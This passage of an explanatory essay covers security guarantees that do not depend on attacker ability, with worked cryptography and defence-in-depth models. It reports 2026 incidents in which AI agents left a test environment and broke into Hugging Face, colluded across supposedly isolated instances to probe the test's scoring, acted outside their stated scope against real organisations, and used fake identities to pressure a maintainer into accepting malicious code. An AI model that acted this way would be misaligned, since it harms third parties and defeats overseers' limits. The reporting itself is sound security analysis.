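# Computer security that does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is

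## What it means for a defence not to depend on the attacker's ability

Computer security protects computers, networks and the data on them from anyone who would read, change or disable them without permission. Most everyday methods stop some attackers and only delay others. A short password keeps out a nosy colleague, but a criminal with a rack of graphics processors can guess it in an hour or two. With a smaller group of methods, the attacker's ability makes no difference as long as certain conditions hold. For example, if two people share a random key as long as their message, keep it secret and use it only once, an eavesdropper who copies the encrypted text learns nothing about the content except its length, no matter how skilled they are or how many computers they have.

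The distinction matters more as attackers improve. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a new model from the AI company Anthropic could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They also argued that defences that block an attack would hold up better against such an attacker than defences that only make the attack tedious.

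### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the program or crafted input that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has a fix, usually because the maker does not know about it. It becomes an N-day once a fix is public but not yet installed on many machines.

A sandbox limits what a program can do when the program is not fully trusted. Whenever the program tries to open a file or send data, the request goes through a checkpoint that allows only what a written policy permits. The sandbox gives little protection if some requests can bypass the checkpoint, so designers aim for complete mediation, which means that every request is checked every time it is made.

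A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Specifications matter because a program can be free of low-level programming errors and still be wrong. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a login function that is meant to admit only authorised users but has a path that lets others in. They call such gaps between code and intention logic bugs.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. A part belongs to it if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not there is good reason to trust that part. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware marker on a region of memory that stops the processor from running anything stored there as a program. Other defences build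 on this protection, which they can do only because the circuit behaves the same way each time.

### Five ways to be a stronger attacker

"Ability" covers several things, and a defence may work differently against each. An attacker can have more computing power or a new insight, such as a mathematical shortcut or a trick with the hardware. They can know more about the target's software, layout and staff. They can be faster or make more attempts. They can also be more persuasive, so that someone on the inside lets them in.

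The chip in a bank card with a four-digit PIN locks after three wrong guesses. Computing power doesn't help a thief guess the PIN, because there is nothing to compute. If the PIN is random, any thief has three chances in 10,000. More attempts on the same card are impossible, though a gang with 10,000 stolen cards can expect to open about three of them. Knowledge helps a good deal if the owner chose a birth year as the PIN. An insight could remove the protection altogether. If the thief found a way to cut the chip's power just before it records a wrong guess, the limit of three would no longer apply, and the thief could eventually try all 10,000 codes. A persuasive caller who claims to be from the bank could also get the PIN by asking the owner for it.

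So whether a PIN withstands a clever thief has no single answer. An attacker with a better machine does not automatically know more about the target. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* argues, drawing on David Lie and Bruce Schneier, that the advantage will go to whoever combines a capable model with knowledge of a specific environment. That is bad news for anyone whose unusual or poorly documented equipment had seemed too obscure to attack.

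### The form of a guarantee

Guarantees that do not depend on ability share a form. Let $S$ be the system and $I$ the interface through which attackers can reach it, such as a keypad, a network port or a stretch of encrypted text. Let $\mathcal{A}_I$ be the class of all attackers who act through $I$, and let $H_1,\dots,H_n$ be a list of assumptions. Then:

$$\text{if } H_1,\dots,H_n \text{ hold, then for every } A \in \mathcal{A}_I:\quad \Pr[\text{bad event when } A \text{ attacks } S] \le \varepsilon$$

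For the bank card, the bad event is that the thief finds the PIN, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0003, and the assumptions include a random PIN, an owner who does not reveal it and a chip that counts guesses correctly. In other cases $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the bad event never happens. Because the statement is "for every" attacker, an argument for it does not depend on predicting what attackers will think of, so it does not go out of date when they think of something new.

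Cryptographers usually write the statement as a game. In a typical one, the attacker chooses two messages, the defender tosses a coin to pick one and encrypts it, and the attacker must work out which it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage, which is how far their success rate departs from one half. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard, under which a system is secure if every efficient attacker, whatever their strategy, has only a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key's length. The proof is normally a reduction, which shows how to turn any winning attacker into a solver for a well-studied mathematical problem. Before this method existed, according to the paper, designers justified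 ciphers with heuristic arguments, and people assumed a cipher was secure until somebody broke it.

Two habits from that tradition are useful well outside cryptography. One is to write down exactly what access the attacker has. Villa and colleagues, who want to apply the method to AI systems, specify whether the attacker can see the model's internals, tamper with its training data, or feed it text while it runs. The other is to state separately what the system must still do when nobody is attacking it, because a computer that nobody can reach would meet most security requirements but be useless.

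If the guarantee is valid and the bad event nevertheless happens more often than $\varepsilon$ allows, then at least one assumption was false. (Coming in by some path other than $I$ is an instance of this, since "there is no other path" is one of the assumptions.) A clever attacker therefore has one route left, which is to find or make a false assumption. Elementary probability gives the total risk:

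$$\Pr[\text{bad event}] \;\le\; \varepsilon + \Pr[H_1 \text{ false}] + \dots + \Pr[H_n \text{ false}]$$

Nothing the attacker does can change $\varepsilon$. The other terms can still depend on the attacker's ability, because an able attacker may well be better at stealing keys, bribing staff or noticing that a chip does not behave as its manual describes. This seriously qualifies the idea of security that does not depend on intelligence. But the defender can now work from a written list of conditions, which people can inspect one at a time, instead of having to consider everything an attacker might try.

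The list has to be complete, though, and a flaw that sat in OpenBSD for 27 years shows what can happen when it isn't. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, numbers the bytes it sends over a connection, as all such systems do. It uses 32-bit numbers that wrap round to zero when they run out. To see which of two numbers came earlier, the code subtracted one from the other and looked at the sign. That works if the two lie within $2^{31}$ of each other, as they always do in legitimate traffic. The programmers relied on this condition, but nothing in the code enforced it for one number that the other machine supplies. As Carlini and colleagues explain, an attacker could place that number about $2^{31}$ away, so that the code treated it as both below one mark and above another. The system then deleted the only entry in an internal list, tried to attach a new entry to the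 one it had just deleted, and crashed.

An assumption can also be false before any attack begins. In a set of hacking tests, Anthropic told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

### Assuming the strongest opponent

The practice of reasoning about every attacker, rather than a likely one, goes back to military ciphers. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in a French military journal that a cipher system should cause its users no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and that only the key should need to be secret. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put the same rule more briefly when he wrote that one should assume the enemy knows the system.

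One practical reason to rely on a secret key rather than a secret design is that armies lose equipment and employees change sides, and a new key takes moments to issue while a new design takes years. Another reason is that one can count how many guesses a random key would take, but nobody can calculate how long an enemy will need to work out a secret design. Kerckhoffs's principle still allows the design to be kept secret, provided that security does not depend on that secrecy.

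Under the principle, the analysis starts by assuming that the attacker has one whole kind of ability, knowledge of the system. Modern security games give the attacker more, often including the right to have any message of their choice encrypted. These assumptions make the "for every" claim practical, because a defence that survives an opponent with all these advantages also survives any opponent with fewer.

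### Where such limits come from

Some defences work by leaving the attacker without enough information. The attacker's data fit every possible answer equally well, so no amount of insight or computing power can identify the right one. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security, and Shannon proved exactly when a cipher has it. The guarantee covers every possible method of guessing from the observed data, including methods no computer could ever finish running. It does not hold if the attacker steals the key.

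Most encryption in use relies instead on the amount of computation an attacker would need. The attacker's data do determine the answer, but extracting it takes too much work. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need roughly eleven trillion years to try them all. The guarantee applies to every method that stays within some limit on the number of steps, but this calculation covers only trying keys one by one. An attacker with enough insight might find a shortcut, and nobody has proved that none exists for the ciphers in common use. Their security is an assumption that people have tried hard to refute, so far without success.

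A third source is formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification and having a machine check each step. The proof covers every input and every sequence of inputs, which testing cannot do. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that testing missed in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every large service. FFmpeg labelled the pieces of each frame with numbers and reserved 65,535 to mean "no piece here". Real videos use a handful of pieces per frame, but a frame built with 65,536 of them would give one piece the reserved number, and the program would then write outside its own memory. The flaw lasted for sixteen years because testers had fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated files without producing such a frame. Someone trying to prove that the program never writes out of bounds would have got stuck at the code responsible.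 Proof partly answers an old complaint about computer security, repeated in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), that an attacker needs a single flaw while the defender must cover every entry point. It does so only for the properties in the specification, and only if the hardware executes the program correctly.

Finally, a defence can rest on physical construction. A data diode is a link with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no software on the receiving machine can send anything back along it, including malicious software that nobody has written yet. This guarantee assumes that the builders followed the design and that no wireless card, memory stick or well-meaning technician provides another route.

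### Hard barriers and friction

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence may weaken considerably against AI-assisted attackers if its value "comes primarily from friction rather than hard barriers". Following the form above, a hard barrier rules out some action for every attacker as long as its stated assumptions hold. Friction makes an attack slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed. Many defences called mitigations are friction almost by definition. *Exploit mitigation* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, describes a mitigation as something that takes a set of bugs and an associated set of exploits and prevents those. This description does not cover exploits outside the set.

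The Cloud Security Alliance puts the warning more strongly, expecting defences that work by making attacks slow and painstaking to fail against a machine that never tires. The evidence so far supports the milder wording. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), Mythos Preview found many memory flaws, including some that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it did not manage to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layers of defence. The result covers only one model in early 2026, but it shows that enough friction can make an attack fail.

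Carlini and colleagues give two examples of hard barriers, and neither fits the label well. The first is address randomisation, known in the kernel as KASLR. The system places its code at a random position in memory each time it starts, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what they are overwriting. This is a real but modest guarantee against an attacker who cannot read any kernel address, since Linux on ordinary 64-bit PCs chooses among about 500 positions for its code. But it assumes that no flaw anywhere in the kernel leaks an address. In one exploit they describe, Mythos Preview used a separate flaw to read eight bytes from a table that is always at the same place, and recovered the kernel's position by subtraction. In another case, the kernel disclosed an address by design. *Mitigating Memory-Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of the University of California, Berkeley's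 CS 161 textbook, takes the stricter position that hardening measures like this are not foolproof and that only a memory-safe language prevents all memory-safety exploits. By the definition used here, address randomisation in a large kernel counts as friction.

Their other example is W^X, the rule that memory may be writable or executable but never both. It has a better claim to be a hard barrier, because it stops an attacker from writing a new program into memory and running it there. But that particular action seldom matters to attackers. In return-oriented programming, they get around the rule by stringing together fragments of code already in the system. Mythos Preview took over a FreeBSD server this way.

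Password rules only slow an attacker down. There are about $6 \times 10^{15}$ possible passwords of eight keyboard characters. An attacker who has stolen a badly protected password file and can test a trillion guesses a second can try them all in under two hours. Passwords that people make up themselves are guessed sooner, and a longer password doesn't help if the user types it into a fake login page.

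Installing a correct patch permanently removes a flaw, so the attacker's ability no longer matters for that flaw. But patching as a general policy does depend on the attacker's ability, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then try to exploit it before users install the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly exploits could be built from 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight. The first took just under an hour, and users would not have received the release containing the fix for another 18 days. The tests ran on that component alone, so an attack on the full browser would take further work. By comparison, the WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. Xiao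 and colleagues want faster patching, but they think reducing the number of exploitable bugs would be more durable, either by moving to memory-safe languages or by adding protections that block whole classes of exploit.

Anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at departures from it, is also friction. An attacker skilled enough to imitate normal activity gets through. High detection rates can mislead. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a language model gatekeeper that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. The 99% is an average over the requests the testers tried, whereas the $\varepsilon$ in a guarantee is an upper limit that holds even for the worst request an attacker can devise.

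Encryption with a long random key is a hard barrier against reading a message's content, assuming the key stays secret, the software is correct and, for most ciphers, there is no shortcut to breaking the cipher. It usually does not hide who wrote to whom and when, and it does not protect a message once the recipient has decrypted it on a machine the attacker controls.

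## The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

Most company networks rely on layers of obstacles: passwords, firewalls, file permissions, and staff who respond to alarms. In 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by running commands themselves) got through such layers in tests and broke into real organisations. Software can repeat an attack thousands of times, so a defender has to know how often one attempt succeeds and how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts.

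### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

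AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With ten runs each, chance alone could explain the improvement over the older version's three. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the older version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

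Both ranges were easy targets. The attacker started with access to the network, faced no active defenders or defensive software, and was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its protections include a single sign-on service, a separate workstation for the administrator, and signed or encrypted internal traffic, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building it and did not plant a way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest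 cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, never solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Zero Energy also had gaps. AISI's review had missed a mistake in a router's settings that let the models reach internal servers from their starting machine, though it gave them no passwords. A Windows feature that protects stored login secrets was off, and the latest security patches were missing. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to attack. There was again no security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security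 Centre (NCSC), who said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the evaluation company Irregular, reports that in separate tests the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but it recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The model scored 52% for evading detection, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at hiding.

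### Intrusions into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, left its test environment and entered Hugging Face's production network. The barrier that failed was flawed software. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, investigated afterwards. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

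The failure at Anthropic was a misconfigured boundary. The company disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

AISI had an incident of its own that month, after deliberately giving its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The prompt stated which networks were in scope, as OpenAI pointed out in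 its own account, but nothing enforced that limit.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it admitted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance where no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent. (How far people can serve as a barrier is a matter for the section on passkeys and approval.)

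AISI's security staff noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour.

People have also deliberately used AI in attacks. Booz Allen mentions an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These accounts don't include the number of failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, but results from the ranges can.

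### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-q)^N$. Therefore:

$$\Pr[\text{at least one success}] = 1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q = 0.3$, the rate for Mythos Preview in April, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 97%. This estimate of $q$ is uncertain because it comes from three successes in ten runs, which give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. But even at 7%, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time.

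An attack with a low success rate can still be likely to work if it is repeated enough. One that works once in a thousand tries on average has a 63% chance of working at least once in a thousand tries. A thousand tries would cost $168,000 at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defences have implicitly relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. A software firm with 50 employees was fairly safe from experts because they had more valuable targets, but it loses that protection if skilled attempts become cheap.

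The formula holds only if $q$ is the success rate against one particular target. Suppose a method always works on 30% of networks and never works on the rest. Its average success rate is 0.3, but ten or even a thousand tries against one randomly chosen network still have only a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University notes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) that worms and other automated attacks have usually behaved this way. They repeat one technique, so a defence that stops one copy stops them all. He asks what happens once attackers are inventive enough to make every attempt different.

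### Lohn's model of layered defence

Suppose an attacker must pass $k$ layers in a single attempt, and passes each with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt then succeeds with probability $p^k$, and the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is:

$$L = 1-(1-p^k)^N$$

When the result is small, it is close to $N p^k$. If $p = 0.1$, the probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts gets through is 63% with four layers but only about 1% with six. Each extra layer cancels a tenfold increase in attempts. Lohn's main finding is that a small addition to the defence can offset exponential growth in the number of attacks.

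Adding layers also works when each layer is weak, but it takes more of them. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time, and ten layers keep the chance that any of five attempts succeeds to about one in a thousand. Keeping the same risk against five million attempts takes 16 or 17 more layers. Lohn acknowledges that defences cost money, slow down computers and annoy users, so a company may not be able to run 27 at once.

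He gives every layer the same $p$, and shows that this is the cautious choice when only the average is known. In his extreme case, one layer always fails and a second never does. Using their average failure probability of 0.5 for both would suggest that a quarter of attempts get through, but none do. The layer with $p = 0$ is a hard barrier, and $N$ does not affect the result as long as the barrier's assumptions hold.

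Lohn also models defences that only delay attackers. If defenders detect intruders at rate $\lambda$, and each layer takes time $\tau$ to pass, an attempt gets through all $k$ layers unnoticed with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau k}$. This probability stays the same if both sides speed up equally, although faster attackers can make more attempts in the same time. It rises sharply if only the attackers speed up. With ten layers and $\lambda\tau = 1$, about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. If attackers become twice as fast and detection does not, about one in 150 succeeds.

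The model varies $N$ while holding $p$ fixed, which is its weak point as a forecast. Lohn does say that AI might raise $p$ by finding better tactics. This would have a severe effect because the higher $p$ would apply at every layer. With six layers and 10,000 attempts, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the risk from 1% to 99.9%. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, and the newer Astra models succeeded in every completed run. No plausible increase in the number of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been as bad for the defender.

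### Attackers that learn

The calculation so far assumes that every attempt starts at the first layer. But a real intruder can reuse a password they have already guessed, so Lohn considers an attacker who never has to break the same layer twice. This attacker fails $(1-p)/p$ times on average before passing one layer and $k(1-p)/p$ times before passing all $k$ layers, so the average number of failures grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The table compares the two cases for $p = 0.1$.

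| Layers | Risk from 10,000 independent attempts | Average failures before a learning attacker is through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | nearly 100% | 18 |
| 4 | 63% | 36 |
| 6 | 1% | 54 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 72 |

Six layers that would withstand thousands of forgetful attackers hold up a learning one for 54 failures. Without detection, layers only postpone the result.

In Lohn's model, detection restores much of the benefit of layered defenses, because every failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker. He assumes that when they do, they repair everything the attacker has broken. His example has 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. With 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is below 5%. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the difficulty of each layer or the detection rate lowers that chance to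 roughly one in a hundred million.

The number of successful break-ins also rises steeply as the detection rate falls. If the detection rate in this example is 2.5% instead of 5%, the formula predicts about 70 successful break-ins. Few organisations know their detection rate to within a factor of two, and they can't estimate it from The Last Ones or Zero Energy because nobody was monitoring either network.

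Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might listen in and fix the weakness. That seems reasonable for rival criminal gangs, but it fits the agents of 2026 poorly. The agents at Hugging Face exchanged tens of thousands of messages. In AISI's runs, one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. A group like this is closer to a single attacker that learns from everyone's failures. Lohn's example requires about 285 failures in total, which is fewer than one per agent in a group of 1,200. Catching one agent also helps little unless the defender repairs what the others have already broken.

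Some attempts happen where no defender could notice them. An attacker can install the same software that the target uses, practise attacking it in private for months, and use only the successful version of the attack on the real network.

### Flaws that several layers share

Layers can also fail together. A password check, file permissions and an activity log look like three defences, but if all of them run on the same operating system, an attacker who controls its kernel can get past all three. Lohn's model leaves this out. A simple extension is to let $c$ be the probability that attackers find a flaw that opens every layer at once:

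$$L = c + (1-c)\left[1-(1-p^k)^N\right]$$

If $c$ is 5%, six layers with $p = 0.1$ have a risk of about 6% from 10,000 attempts, compared with 1% under the earlier formula. With twenty layers, the risk is still 5%. Beyond a certain point, another layer of the same kind is a waste of money, and the defender does better to look for what the existing layers have in common. The router mistake in Zero Energy was a milder case of a shared flaw. Before the models had done anything, it put them closer to their target than the design intended.

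The National Academies expect the longer-term answer to be layered defence in which AI continuously looks for flaws and repairs them. This would lower $p$ and $c$ and raise the detection rate. The section on building infrastructure on proof discusses whether defenders can do this faster than attackers improve.

### A limit on the number of tries

A defender can also limit $N$, as the chip in a bank card does. If a device has a random six-digit PIN and locks permanently after ten wrong guesses, any attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the PIN, because there are a million possible codes. Learning from wrong guesses barely helps, since each one rules out only a single code. Without the limit, a machine making one guess a second would try every code in under twelve days.

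This works because a PIN guess is a definite event that must pass through one place, where it can be counted. Nobody can count attempts on a whole network this way.

The guarantee then depends on the counter. A well-designed device keeps it in a separate chip, together with the secret key that the PIN unlocks. The chip has to record each attempt before it checks the code, to rule out the power-cutting trick from the bank card example. It must also prevent anyone from restoring an older copy of its memory, which would give an attacker the ten guesses again. The key must never leave the chip in a form that lets someone test guesses elsewhere, because an ordinary computer can try a million codes very quickly.

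For an online account, the counter is on the provider's server, so an intruder who controls the server can reset it. As with the gang's stolen bank cards, a limit on each account doesn't limit the total number of guesses. An attacker who makes ten guesses at each of 100,000 accounts with random six-digit codes has a 63% chance of opening at least one. Lohn lists account lock-outs among the ways defenders can slow an attack, but a permanent lock lets anyone shut out the owner by deliberately guessing wrong. Many services use a delay instead, which is another form of friction. An attacker limited to one guess an hour can try 8,760 codes in a year, a little under 1% of the million possible codes.

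## The one-time pad and other secrets no computation can recover

An eavesdropper who has recorded an encrypted message can try keys on their own machine, where nobody can limit the number of guesses. A cipher meant to resist every attacker must therefore stay secure even if the attacker tries every key. The one-time pad does, because its key is random, is as long as the message, and is used only once.

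To encrypt by hand, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each key letter to the message letter in the same position, and subtracts 26 from any sum above 25. With the key QCVJM, the message NORTH becomes DQMCT. For the first letter, N (13) plus Q (16) is 29, and subtracting 26 leaves 3, which is D. The recipient decrypts by subtracting the same key. Computers do the equivalent with bits.

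An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can decrypt DQMCT under all $26^5$ = 11,881,376 keys. Four of the results are:

| Key tried | Decryption of DQMCT |
|---|---|
| QCVJM | NORTH |
| LCSJM | SOUTH |
| BCMKA | COAST |
| DPYLA | ABORT |

The full list contains every five-letter string exactly once. The eavesdropper could have written out the same list before intercepting anything.

### Perfect secrecy

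Shannon gave this property a precise form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Let $M$ be the message, $K$ the key and $C$ the ciphertext, meaning the encrypted text. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message $m$ and every ciphertext $c$ that can occur,

$$\Pr[M=m \mid C=c] = \Pr[M=m].$$

Someone who thought NORTH was 70% likely before seeing the ciphertext should still think it is 70% likely afterwards.

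The proof for the pad is short. Take messages of $n$ letters. For any $m$ and $c$, exactly one key turns $m$ into $c$, namely $c-m$, worked out letter by letter. The key is uniformly random and has nothing to do with the message, so $\Pr[C=c \mid M=m] = 26^{-n}$. This number is the same for every $m$, so it is also the overall probability $\Pr[C=c]$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\Pr[M=m \mid C=c] = \frac{\Pr[C=c \mid M=m]\,\Pr[M=m]}{\Pr[C=c]} = \Pr[M=m].$$

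Nothing in the argument mentions computers or time. In the cryptographers' game with two messages of equal length, the attacker's advantage is exactly zero.

The theorem covers only whether an attacker can learn the message from the ciphertext. An attacker who already knows that the message is NORTH can change it to SOUTH without learning the key, by adding 5 to the first letter of the ciphertext and 3 to the third. The recipient then decrypts the altered ciphertext, IQPCT, with the correct key and reads SOUTH.

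### Why the key has to be so long

Shannon also proved that no cipher can have perfect secrecy with a key shorter than the message. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, an eavesdropper who decrypts a ciphertext under every key will not get every possible message, and can rule out the ones that never appear.

The general version uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: $H(X) = -\sum_x \Pr[x]\log_2 \Pr[x]$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random 128-bit key has 128. Write $H(X \mid Y)$ for the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Perfect secrecy means that $H(M \mid C) = H(M)$. Decryption has to work, so $H(M \mid K,C) = 0$. Then

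$$H(M) = H(M \mid C) \le H(M,K \mid C) = H(K \mid C) + H(M \mid K,C) = H(K \mid C) \le H(K).$$

The key must have at least as much entropy as the message. Using a program to stretch a 128-bit seed into a gigabyte of random-looking key doesn't meet this requirement, because the result still has at most 128 bits of entropy.

A one-terabyte disk can hold enough random data to encrypt nearly four years of continuous speech at ordinary telephone quality, so storage is no longer the main difficulty. But somebody has to carry a copy of the disk to the other party and guard both copies, and every pair of correspondents needs its own pad. A thousand people who all want to write to one another would need 499,500 pads.

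### Unicity distance

A cipher with a short key can still leave the eavesdropper uncertain for a while. A random letter carries $\log_2 26$, or about 4.7, bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 because readers can largely predict it from the letters before it. The difference, about 3.2 bits, is called redundancy. It lets an eavesdropper recognise a wrong key, which almost always produces gibberish.

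Suppose the key has $H(K)$ bits of entropy and the language has $D$ bits of redundancy per letter. If a wrong key produces random letters, then $n$ of them form sensible text with probability of roughly $2^{-nD}$. The expected number of wrong keys that still produce sensible text is therefore about

$$2^{H(K)} \times 2^{-nD} = 2^{H(K)-nD}.$$

The expected number of wrong keys that give a plausible message falls to about one when $n = H(K)/D$. Shannon called this length the unicity distance. For a 128-bit key and English text, it is 128 / 3.2 = 40 letters. After 20 letters, about $2^{64}$ wrong keys still give a plausible message. After 50, the chance that any wrong key does is about one in four billion. If the attacker already knows part of the message, such as the standard opening of a file format, about 16 known bytes are enough to determine the key.

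Beyond that point only the work of finding the key protects the message, and the unicity distance tells you nothing about how much work that is. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has $26!$ keys, or about 88 bits, and a unicity distance of about 28 letters. People solve such ciphers in newspaper puzzle columns. The standard cipher AES with a 128-bit key has a unicity distance only a little longer, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to break it. (Public-key encryption starts beyond the point of uniqueness, since the published key already determines the private one.)

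A one-time pad adds 4.7 bits of key for each letter of the message, but the redundancy of English removes only 3.2 bits of uncertainty about the key per letter. The number of sensible decryptions therefore grows with the length of the message, reaching about $2^{150}$ for 100 letters.

### Splitting a secret into shares

Extra copies of a key make it harder to lose but easier to steal. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among three people so that any two can recover it, while one alone learns nothing about it.

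The arithmetic is modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Take 13, and let the secret be 9. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 12, say 6, and forms the line $f(x) = 9 + 6x$. The three shares are points on it:

- $f(1) = 15$, which leaves 2
- $f(2) = 21$, which leaves 8
- $f(3) = 27$, which leaves 1

Two points determine a line. The holders of shares 1 and 2 subtract to get the slope, 8 − 2 = 6, then subtract the slope from share 1 to get the value at $x = 0$, which is 2 − 6 = −4, or 9 modulo 13. The holders of shares 1 and 3 find a difference of 1 − 2 = −1, or 12 modulo 13, over two steps, so they also get a slope of 6 and a value of 9.

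The holder of share 2 alone knows that $s + 2a = 8$, where $s$ is the secret and $a$ is the slope. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 4. If it were 1, the slope would be 10, because 1 + 20 = 21, which is 8 modulo 13. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope uniformly, so the share leaves all 13 as likely as they were before. The proof is the same as for the one-time pad, with the slope as the key. If the owner had avoided a slope of zero because it looked too simple, the holder of share 2 could rule out 8 as the secret.

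To require $t$ people instead of two, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree $t-1$, and any $t-1$ shares reveal nothing about the secret. The prime must be larger than the secret, so a real system sharing a 128-bit key uses one above $2^{128}$.

The scheme assumes that the owner destroys the original and the random numbers. It also assumes that the holders supply their true shares, because a false share yields a wrong secret without any sign of error. Whoever combines the shares has the whole key and can use it alone, so the scheme is weaker than requiring several people to approve each action.

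### One-time authentication

A similar line can stop the attacker who turned NORTH into SOUTH. The two parties share two random numbers $a$ and $b$, both below a prime $p$. The sender attaches to the message $m$, written as a number below $p$, the tag

$$t = a \cdot m + b \pmod p.$$

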